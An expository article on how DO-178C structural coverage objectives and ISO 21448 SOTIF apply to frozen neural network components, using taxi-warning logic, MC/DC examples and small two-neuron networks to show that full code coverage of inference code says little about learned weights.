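# Structural coverage under DO-178C and functional insufficiency under ISO 21448: what each can show about a neural network component

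## The two standards and the neural network component

DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, is the standard that aviation authorities accept as a basis for approving software on board aircraft. Among other things, it requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code their tests have exercised. ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation on the road.

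Engineers in both industries want to use neural networks, chiefly to interpret camera images. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe machine-learned functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements, and most of the difficulty with DO-178C comes from that difference. A developer cannot point to a line of code that makes a network recognise a sign. ISO 21448 is newer and explicitly mentions machine learning, but manufacturers must work out for themselves what evidence to collect and why it is enough.

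### How severity fixes the assurance level

Aircraft certification starts with engineers listing the aircraft's functions, allocating them to systems, and assessing how each could fail and how serious the result would be. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) assesses a network that identifies which lamp or other device is wired to an aircraft computer. Mistaking a lamp's colour has no safety effect, but driving another device as though it were a lamp could start a fire, which the paper classes as catastrophic. The software's level depends on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft.

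The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises five classes of severity for failure conditions. For four of them, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives an average probability per flight hour that the failure condition should not exceed. DO-178C has a level for each class, from A to E, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives apply. An objective is a single result that the developer must achieve, such as "statement coverage is achieved". The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for airborne software.

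| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
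| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | order of 10⁻³ or less | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | 0 |

The probabilities apply to failure conditions of the installed system. Engineers can calculate them for parts that wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and has no effect until some input exposes it. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing can find such mistakes in a simple system, but that in a complex one it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effect, the more rigorous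 the work has to be. Development assurance gives confidence in how the software was developed, but it does not produce a failure rate for the program.

The level a system needs depends on how its output is used, even when its task stays the same. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) consider three variants of a camera system that recognises airport signs. If the system only shows the pilot which signs it has found, a failure is minor because the pilot still watches the taxiway and keeps full control, so level D is enough. If it warns the crew or applies the brakes when the aircraft crosses a holding-position sign without clearance, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

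### What DO-178C requires at each level

RTCA, an American standards organisation, issued the first DO-178 in 1982. Version B, a complete rewrite, introduced the present five levels in 1992. Version C, issued in December 2011, updated B, so the objectives took shape well before developers considered using deep neural networks in aircraft.

DO-178C describes a chain of documents that ends in a running program. Suppose a system requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft taxis too fast. A high-level requirement then states that the software must give the warning whenever the aircraft is on the ground and its speed exceeds 30 knots. Low-level requirements specify the variables, the order of the checks and the treatment of a missing speed reading, in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. The source code is then compiled into executable code, which runs on the aircraft's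 computer. At each step, somebody checks that the new item agrees with the one above it and records links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Structural coverage then measures which parts of the code those tests have reached.

The level determines how much of this chain a project must document. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C as a structured argument, level by level. At level D, the argument rests on the premises that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds the low-level requirements, the source code and the first coverage measure, which counts the statements the tests execute. At level B, the developer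 must also cover the outcomes of decisions in the code, and people who did not produce the work must do more of the checks. Level A extends those independence requirements and adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the most demanding coverage measure.

The number of objectives in the table rises most between levels D and C, from 26 to 62, and this is also where a sign reader has trouble meeting them. A high-level requirement for a sign reader is easy to write, but nobody can write the detailed rules for getting from the brightness of several hundred thousand pixels to the words "holding position", which is the main reason to use a neural network.

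All of this reasoning concerns correctness. A separate system safety process addresses whether the requirements describe a safe function, and Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C fundamentally relies on it. A program can satisfy all its requirements and still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong or missing.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, but the activities DO-178C describes for meeting those objectives are suggestions, and the applicant may propose others to the authority.

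### How road vehicles divide the work

Two standards cover what can go wrong inside a road vehicle's own electronics. The first, ISO 26262, deals with faults. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) addresses hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour", where a memory chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake and the system departs from what its designers intended. It grades the rigour required from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, but ISO 21448 does not. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO (2022) lists the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence as a separate entry within its scope. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes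 a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. A search for faults would find nothing, because the camera works and the program runs as designed.

The automotive counterpart to the runway sign reader is a pedestrian detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one built as part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in an industrial driving simulator. The team published both the software and the argument for its safety. SMIRK's network can miss a person in the road even when nothing has malfunctioned. More generally, Borg and colleagues point out that a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous, because its perception is insufficient or because the system is not robust enough for its operating conditions.

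Those conditions form the operational design domain, or ODD. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a claim that a detector works covers snow or darkness. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal ODD, but the method they followed still calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence in the safety argument for the learned component. For the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues turned the operating conditions into requirements on the images used for training and testing. The images had to show signs at three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), at several times of day and in fair weather, rain, snow and fog. The camera had to be 10 to 16 metres from the sign, between 1.0 and 1.9 metres above the ground and no more than 2 metres to the side of the sign's centre line. The images came from flight simulators, so even a perfect score on them would not show how well the network performs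 with a real camera on a real taxiway.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation made of small steps that are nearly all alike. The simplest kind is the feedforward network, in which numbers pass from input to output without looping back. Its unit is the neuron. A neuron takes numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and adds one more number, the bias b:

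z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies a function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z), where z is the sum. A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and bias 0.1. For inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. With the inputs swapped, the sum is 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −1.0, and the output is 0.

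Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the ReLU or a similar function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In an image network, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The last layer outputs a score for each possible answer, such as each type of sign, and in a detector also the position of a box around the object. Image networks are mostly convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Both the sign reader and SMIRK use detectors from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which locate and classify objects in a single pass. The main part of the sign reader's YOLO network has 19 layers.

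The weights, a term that from here on includes the biases, come from training. Developers collect example images and label each one with the right answer. A program runs the network on the examples and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the labels. It then works out, for every weight w, how L would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

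w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After many repetitions, the loss stops falling by much. The developers then test the network on labelled images not used in training. If they are satisfied, they freeze the weights, meaning they store them in a file and no longer change them.

The vehicle carries this file and the inference code, the program that reads the weights and carries out the multiplications, additions and ReLUs. A programmer can write that code from an ordinary specification, and the code contains nothing about signs or pedestrians. If someone replaced the file with the result of another training run, the same code would do a different job.

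### Why "non-deterministic" is the wrong objection

The discussion here covers only networks that developers have trained offline and then frozen. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) set the same limit in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. A network that keeps learning in service poses a further difficulty because it changes after it has been tested.

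Once a neural network's weights are frozen, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and the same image gives the same output every time. It is therefore a mistake to say, as people often do, that such a network cannot satisfy aviation standards because it is non-deterministic. EUROCAE itself, the European body that publishes ED-12C, writes of the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems on the page of its working group for artificial intelligence. Training does involve chance, because the weights usually start from random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order, so two runs on the same data produce two different networks. But the aircraft carries only one of them, and training is over by then. Computers do round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and parallel processors do not always keep to one order.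 Developers can fix the order, and conventional numerical software has the same problem.

People who call networks non-deterministic usually mean instead that nobody can predict what a network will do with an image that nobody has tried. This is a real and much more serious problem. A frozen network that passes a test today will also pass it tomorrow, but it is far less clear what the pass shows about a slightly different image, with the sun a little lower or a patch of rubber on the sign. With the taxi-speed warning, an engineer can read the code, see that 31 and 35 knots take the same path, and treat one test as evidence about both. An engineer cannot read a network's weights this way. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider it practically impossible to trace the values of the weights to particular functions of the model.

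### Letter and purpose

Structural coverage concerns this inference from tested to untested behaviour. A project meets a coverage objective *in letter* when its tests reach the required percentage. It meets the objective *in purpose* when reaching that percentage supports the conclusion it is meant to support under DO-178C, which is roughly that the requirements-based tests have been thorough and that the program contains no code whose behaviour nobody asked for. In conventional software, a project that meets the objective in letter usually meets it in purpose too, because the code specifies the behaviour.

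Tests of a neural network can reach the required structural coverage percentages without showing anything about unintended behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues judge the structural coverage objectives to be "achievable" for the code of a learned model but "generally not representative" of it, because the code's control flow is very simple and the arrays of weights determine the model's behaviour. Much of the disagreement about networks and DO-178C comes from people who have considered only whether the coverage is achievable or only whether it is informative.

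If structural coverage does fail in its purpose, the next question is whether other evidence could serve that purpose. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting document seldom explain why a given set of objectives is sufficient, but statement coverage is one of the few cases where they do give a reason. An applicant can therefore judge a substitute against a stated purpose. Researchers have proposed measuring coverage on the neurons instead of the code, and controlling the training data much as one controls requirements. ISO 21448 suggests a different approach, since it organises its evidence around known and unknown driving scenarios and the conditions in them that expose a weakness. The maker of a pedestrian detector would produce this evidence in addition to meeting ISO 26262, which still applies to the same software, but the maker of a runway sign reader would have to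 use it in place of an existing DO-178C objective. The authority would have to agree to that substitution.

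## What structural coverage is meant to show

If an applicant wants to replace structural coverage with other evidence, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires the alternative means of compliance to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Judging equivalence requires knowing what the coverage objectives measure and what a developer may conclude from 100% coverage.

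### Statements, decisions and conditions

The definitions rest on two terms. A condition is an expression that is either true or false and contains no "and", "or" or "not", such as "speed > 30". A decision consists of one or more conditions, joined by such operators if there are several. It need not belong to an "if": a line that merely stores the value of "B or C" for later use also contains a decision. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define the three measures in DO-178 as follows:

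- Statement coverage: the tests have executed every statement in the program at least once.
- Decision coverage: the tests have used every point of entry and exit in the program, and every decision has come out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests achieve decision coverage, every condition has taken both values, and the tests have shown that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

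The tutorial deals with DO-178B, but version C keeps the same measures at the same levels. They appear in Table A-7 of the standard, along with the other objectives for test coverage:

| Objective in Table A-7 | What the developer must achieve | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Test coverage of high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | Test coverage of low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| 5 | MC/DC | A |
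| 6 | Decision coverage | A, B |
| 7 | Statement coverage | A, B, C |
| 8 | Coverage of data coupling and control coupling | A, B, C |
| 9 | Verification of compiled code that has no counterpart in the source code | A |

A level D project must show that its high-level requirements have adequate tests, but not how much of the code those tests reached.

Statement coverage is a weak measure. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate this with two lines of code. The first divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0, and the second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 executes every statement, but it would give the same result if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line. Decision coverage requires each decision to be both true and false at least once, but it can still miss a condition. For the decision "A or B", a test with only A true and a test with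 both false achieve decision coverage, yet a program that ignored B would pass both tests.

The supporting document to DO-178C gives reasons for measuring coverage, but few for assigning each measure to its level. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway found only that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for level C and considered decision coverage sufficient for the greater hazard at level B. The choice of MC/DC for level A is better documented. The committee wanted developers to explore every logical expression completely, but recognised that this was impractical. It settled on MC/DC, a compromise that came from hardware testing and that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software.

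Testing every combination is impractical for large decisions, because a decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five level A systems from 1995. About 81% had a single condition, but 42 had more than 15, and two had at least 36. A complete test of 36 independent conditions takes about 69 billion runs, or 22 years at 100 runs a second, while MC/DC can take as few as 37 runs.

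### MC/DC on one decision

Suppose the taxi-speed warning must sound when the aircraft is on the ground (A) and its speed exceeds 30 knots (B), or when the crew presses a test button (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C". With T for true and F for false, in the order A, B, C, four of the eight possible tests are enough:

| Test | Situation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | On the ground, fast, button not pressed | yes |
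| FTF | In the air, fast, button not pressed | no |
| TFF | On the ground, slow, button not pressed | no |
| TFT | On the ground, slow, button pressed | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. TTF and TFF do the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. Lee and Nam (2025), in *EQ-Robin*, write the rule formally. For a decision F and each condition i, the tests must include two inputs x and y such that

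xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, F(x) ≠ F(y), and xⱼ = yⱼ for every other condition j.

Such inputs form an independence pair. One test can belong to several pairs, as TTF does here, so three conditions need only four tests. If each condition occurs only once in the decision, the minimum number of tests is one more than the number of conditions.

Lee and Nam point out that a minimal set of tests is fragile, because some combinations may be impossible or unsafe to produce. Without TFT, the pair FTF and FTT could still show the effect of C. But A has only one pair, which includes FTF, so losing FTF would leave no way to show A's effect. A condition that occurs twice, as A does in "(A and B) or (A and C)", causes a similar difficulty, because changing one occurrence also changes the other. DO-178C therefore also accepts pairs in which other conditions change, if those changes could not have affected the outcome.

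Tests can pass and achieve full MC/DC even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", so that the test button works only on the ground. All four tests in the table still pass and achieve full MC/DC. A test that presses the button in flight would expose the mistake, but a tester has a reason to write one only if there is a requirement for the button to work in flight.

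The result also depends on how the programmer has laid out the logic. Code for "(P or Q) and R" can be written in two ways that behave identically. If the code first stores "P or Q" and then combines the stored value with R, Hayhurst and colleagues show that the tests TFT, FTF and FFT achieve MC/DC on both lines. If the code has the whole expression on one line, the same tests do not achieve MC/DC, because no pair shows the effect of Q while R is true.

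### Coupling and compiled code

Objective 8 concerns the connections between components. *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) gives DO-178C's definitions of two kinds of coupling. Data coupling is a component's dependence on data that it does not exclusively control. Control coupling is the manner or degree in which one component influences the execution of another. The warning component has data coupling with the component that supplies the speed. Each could pass its own tests even if one used knots and the other used metres per second. The two also have control coupling if the warning component must run only after the speed component has finished.

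DO-178C requires an analysis to confirm that the requirements-based tests have exercised both data coupling and control coupling, according to *Data Coupling & Control Coupling*, a white paper from the testing-tool maker LDRA. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( )* (2017) adds that the two analyses differ in type and purpose and that a project needs both. Neither analysis has an agreed measure. A 2007 FAA handbook, which draws on research by Boeing, notes that objective 8, unlike the three code measures, has no measurable criterion. It proposes counting the dependencies between components that the tests have exercised. A blog post by Rapita Systems says the search for a universal measure has since proved "elusive and divisive". DO-178C thus already has a coverage objective that developers meet by argument and agreement with the authority,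 not by reaching a standard percentage.

Objective 9 applies only at level A and deals with instructions that the compiler adds. Developers usually measure coverage on the source code, but a compiler can add instructions that correspond to no source statement, such as a check that an index lies within its table. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing specialist Boris Beizer that tests with 100% statement coverage of logic-heavy source code might reach 75% or less of the compiled statements. The developer must verify that any instructions that can't be traced to source code are correct. This doesn't require repeating MC/DC on the compiled program, although many people believe it does.

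### Tests first, measurement afterwards

DO-178C sets the order of testing. Testers first derive the tests and expected results from the requirements. A reviewer then checks that every requirement has adequate tests, for abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. The team measures structural coverage only after this review, usually with a tool that inserts probes into the code to record what runs. Because the probes change the program, the team normally runs the same tests on the unmodified code and compares the results.

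Writing tests from requirements is slow. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration that included Rolls-Royce, reports that low-level tests take an average of two days per function, including debugging and review. DO-178C does not accept coverage from tests written by looking at the code to see which lines remain, though this would be much quicker. If the programmer typed 40 knots instead of 30, a tester who works from the code will try 39 and 41, see the program behave as written, and report full coverage of a faulty decision. The tester also can't notice a requirement that the programmer forgot, because there is no code to prompt the test.

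When the measurement shows that the tests have missed some code, the developer must find out why. DO-178C lists four possible causes, which the taxi warning can illustrate:

- A missing test. A requirement covers the loss of the speed reading, but nobody tried it. The tester writes the test from that requirement.
- A missing requirement. The programmer sensibly made the software hold the last good reading for two seconds, but no document mentions this. Engineers add the requirement, assess its effect on safety, and test it.
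- Extraneous code, including dead code. A branch for an older type of sensor survives from a previous project and serves no requirement. The developer removes it and checks what the removal affects.
- Deactivated code. A requirement calls for a display in kilometres per hour, but only for another customer's aircraft. The developer shows that nothing can switch it on by accident, and tests it separately if some approved configuration uses it.

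A coverage gap can also reveal a simple coding error. In an example by Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The programmer mistakenly writes "B and (B xor C)". All four requirements-based tests give the right answer, but the coverage analysis shows a gap because whenever B is false, the misplaced B makes the whole decision false and hides the effect of the "xor". The tester returns to the requirement to write the missing test and finds the wrong letter in the code.

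### From covered code to absence of unintended behaviour

Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official explanation that structural coverage analysis provides evidence that the developer has verified the code to the degree its software level requires, helps establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were, and supports the demonstration that the software contains no unintended functions. The last purpose is the reason for examining code at all. The committee drafting DO-178B realised that tests written from requirements may never run code that nobody linked to a requirement.

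The FAA handbook illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one for the requirements and one for the implementation. The overlap is function that the requirements cover and the software implements, and requirements-based tests can show whether it is implemented correctly. The rest of the requirements circle is missing function. A review of requirements coverage reveals it, but structural coverage generally does not, because there is no code to leave unexercised. The rest of the implementation circle is function that nobody specified, which structural coverage reveals but a review of requirements coverage generally does not.

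The reasoning that leads from a coverage figure to a conclusion about behaviour comes down to four premises, the last of which depends on the other three:

1. Testers derive the tests from the requirements and not from the code.
2. The design decisions that determine the program's behaviour appear as structure in its code.
3. Each piece of that structure traces to a requirement.
4. Structure that the tests have not exercised therefore signals either a gap in the tests or requirements, or a function that nobody requested.

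Premise 1 makes the coverage measurement informative. If tests were written to reach particular lines, they would reach them whether or not a requirement called for those lines, so an unrequested function would no longer show up as a gap in coverage.

Premise 2 holds well for the taxi warning, where the ground check, the speed comparison and the treatment of a missing reading each have their own statement or condition. It holds less well for arithmetic, because a single test can fully cover a line that returns (x + y) / z without trying z = 0. A neural network is an extreme case because its behaviour comes from its weights.

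Premise 3 takes effort to maintain, because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues imagine a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer reads the red lamp directly, and another infers red from the fact that neither green nor yellow is on. They treat the two versions as equivalent, which they are as long as exactly one lamp is lit. If all three lamps fail, the second version reports a red light. A tester who has only the requirement does not know which version the programmer chose. DO-178C therefore has developers record such choices as derived requirements, so that they are also tested and assessed for safety. Derived requirements arise during design and do not follow directly from higher-level requirements.

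Premise 4 is a much stronger reason to investigate unexercised code than to trust exercised code. Unexercised code always needs an explanation, but fully exercised code may still be wrong, like the decision with the misplaced brackets. The official explanation therefore refers to a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions, not to proof. Holloway's provisional list of DO-178C's claims includes a stronger one, that structural coverage analysis identifies the unintended functions in the software. The four premises do not support this stronger claim, because a test can run an unrequested function without anyone noticing its effect.

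### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Researchers have tested part of this reasoning on ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) ran the largest of the early studies, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, on five open-source Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from those the developers had written. They then made thousands of small artificial changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected more, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate, and stricter coverage measures predicted detection no better than statement coverage. They conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality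 target.

Holmes later disputed the method as a co-author of *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed, because in practice developers raise coverage by adding tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built sets of tests by adding ones that increased coverage, and the chance of catching the fault rose with coverage. They also review a study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and others, in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of artificial faults. The more demanding measures did no better in that study either.

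Both results are hard to apply to DO-178C. The complete test suites of the five programs in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study reached between 27% and 91% statement coverage, and between 9% and 70% on a measure similar to MC/DC, whereas an aviation developer must account for every gap below 100%. That difference may matter, since some of the twelve earlier studies they survey found a relationship only at very high coverage. The poor results for the stricter measures are also weaker evidence against MC/DC than they seem, because MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage when a decision has a single condition, and four out of five expressions in the avionics count were of that kind. Any benefit would come from the few complex decisions, and an average over a whole program can easily hide it. Most importantly, the experiments measured whether tests catch mistakes in code that is supposed to be there.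 None measured how often a coverage gap reveals a function that nobody requested, which is the purpose of coverage most in doubt for neural networks.

The service record of airborne software gives some indirect support for structural coverage. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a 2016 review for the FAA, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues judged avionics software to be expensive but relatively free from errors. That record reflects the whole process, however, and nobody has isolated coverage's contribution. They also cite a 2013 remark by the computer scientist John Rushby that every commercial avionics software incident reported until then came from incorrect requirements for individual components. The components worked as their requirements stated, so even complete structural coverage would not have revealed the errors.

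## Covering the code that runs a neural network

A neural network's inference code is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a developer can usually cover all of it with very few tests. Those tests may show almost nothing about the weights. A reader can check both points by hand on a network with two neurons.

### Three networks with the same code

The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and should output the distance between them, |x₁ − x₂|. Its neurons have no biases:

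z₁ = x₁ − x₂

z₂ = x₂ − x₁

output = relu(z₁) + relu(z₂)

If the inputs differ, exactly one of the two sums is positive, and it equals the distance. A programmer would normally write the inference code as a loop. In the version below, w holds the weights inside the neurons and v holds the output's weight for each neuron.

```
y = 0
for i = 1 to 2:
    z = w[i,1]*x1 + w[i,2]*x2
    if z > 0:
        y = y + v[i]*z
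return y
```

Suppose a tester tries only the input (1, 0). On the first pass through the loop, z is 1 and the code adds it to y. On the second pass, z is −1 and the code skips the addition. The test executes every statement, and "z > 0" and the loop's check for remaining neurons each evaluate to both true and false. Each decision has a single condition, so this also satisfies MC/DC. The output of 1 is correct, and this single test reaches 100% on all three of DO-178C's code measures.

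Changing one weight, v₂, from 1 to −1 makes the output relu(z₁) − relu(z₂), which equals x₁ − x₂. This "subtracting network" runs on the same code, passes the same test and has the same coverage, but it is wrong whenever x₂ is larger than x₁. At (0, 1), for example, it outputs −1 instead of 1.

A programmer who wants faster code might unroll the loop and give each neuron its own branch:

```
z1 = w11*x1 + w12*x2
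z2 = w21*x1 + w22*x2
y = 0
if z1 > 0:
    y = y + v1*z1
if z2 > 0:
    y = y + v2*z2
return y
```

The input (1, 0) now leaves the last addition unexecuted, so even statement coverage is incomplete. To close the gap, the tester goes back to the requirement for a case in which x₂ is larger. The obvious choice is (0, 1), so measuring coverage has led the tester to an input that exposes the subtracting network.

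It does not help with a third network, in which z₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − 2x₁. This "doubling network" passes both tests with full coverage of the unrolled code.

| Input | Correct output | Subtracting network | Doubling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For positive inputs, the doubling network is wrong whenever the two numbers differ. It passes the tests only because each contains a zero, which hides the doubled weight. The input (5, 1) takes the same path through the code as (1, 0), so even a rule that required tests of every path might miss the fault. Along any one path, the network computes a weighted sum, and one correct answer is not enough to determine two weights.

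A competent tester would find both faults, because the requirement plainly calls for testing the numbers in both orders and including a few pairs without a zero. But with the doubling network, coverage would not have shown a less careful tester that test cases were missing. The requirement for a sign reader does not provide a comparable list of cases to test.

### Code without decisions

The programmer can also remove the decisions altogether. Many processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers, and with it the last lines of the unrolled code shrink to one:

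```
y = v1*max(0,z1) + v2*max(0,z2)
```

Any single test now gives full coverage, including the input (0, 0). All three networks correctly output 0 for that input, as does a network whose weights are all zero. Some ways of avoiding a branch do not have this effect. If the programmer multiplies z by the truth value of "z > 0", the line still contains a decision in DO-178C's sense.

Coverage tools add another way for the results to depend on how programmers write the code. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes a compiler that measures MC/DC by matching conditions to branches in the program's flow, but a max instruction has no branch. Tools can also be wrong. A study for the FAA under DO-178B ran a prototype set of test programs through three coverage tools and found anomalies in each.

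Conventional software has a milder form of the same problem. For six realistic avionics systems, Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, generated tests that gave the highest achievable MC/DC on a version that stored intermediate results in separate variables. They then ran the same tests on an equivalent version that used the full expressions instead of those variables. Coverage fell for all six systems, by 29.5% on average, and in one case from 100% to 13.6%. The experiment did not measure missed faults, but Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that the ability of MC/DC tests to find faults also depends heavily on program structure. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, warn that developers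 can "cheat" the measure by restructuring a program.

In those avionics systems, a developer could write the logic out in full and measure its coverage more strictly. Rewriting a neural network's inference code does not make this possible. Even if the developer writes every weight into the source code as a constant, each neuron is still a line of arithmetic that one test executes.

### Larger networks

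*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes inference code for real avionics computers. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so a neural network estimates it at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, over 25 time steps. The team assumed the function needs level C. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its results from one time step into the next. Its code consists of loops of fixed length and branches for a "clamp", which replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.

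According to the published equations, each unit of the network applies the clamp five times per time step, and the network processes the record once forwards and once backwards, for a total of 250 uses per unit in a single takeoff. If every use calls the same function, a single test is likely to run all of its branches.

If the code contains a separate copy of the clamp for each use, full coverage may be impossible. One of the five clamps limits a value calculated by multiplying and adding numbers that other clamps have already kept at 0 or above. That value can't be negative, so no input can reach the branch for negative numbers. In unrolled code, a neuron whose sum is never positive for any valid input also leaves a branch unreachable. The developer would have to remove or justify the unreachable branch, although the network behaves identically with a single shared clamp.

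*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for five tasks, including digit recognition, driving and malware detection. Ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% coverage for every network, and one input was enough for most. The paper used this result to argue for a measure based on neurons instead. The figures are weaker evidence about airborne software than they may seem, because they give only the share of lines executed in Python programs. They don't include decision coverage, MC/DC or any compiled library that the Python code calls.

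Aviation researchers have nevertheless relied on this result. In their 2022 analysis of level D software, Dmitriev and colleagues quote the sentence about a single random input to support their judgement about structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that one test case can give 100% coverage, so the measures can no longer distinguish thorough from superficial testing. Neither paper reports a new measurement.

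Bezzecchi and colleagues' explanation is that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. That accounts for statement coverage of looped code, but not for decision coverage in general. In the unrolled example, the input (1, 0) makes the code calculate both sums but produces only one outcome for each of the two decisions. The claim about a single test therefore holds for code in which the neurons share their branches or have none, but not for every program that could run a network.

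### Where the inference from coverage fails

The conclusion drawn from coverage under DO-178C depends on the assumption that the design decisions behind a program's behaviour appear as structure in its code. This assumption fails for the three small networks, which share every line of code but behave differently because of six numbers that the code reads. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that the trained parameters are at least as important as the code that processes them.

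Every loop in a neural network's inference code may trace to a requirement, but that requirement is to multiply two tables of numbers, not to recognise a holding-position sign. Finding code that tests don't exercise can still reveal an unrequested function that a programmer wrote, but not one that arose in training, because a learned function has no code of its own.

Pei and colleagues give an example of a conventional program that misbehaves for only one input value out of billions. Random tests would almost certainly miss that value, but a coverage report would show that a branch never ran. They contrast this with an actual fault in a driving network. The network correctly steered left for one road scene, but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same picture. No branch in the inference code deals with darker pictures, so seeking full coverage would not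 lead testers to try one.

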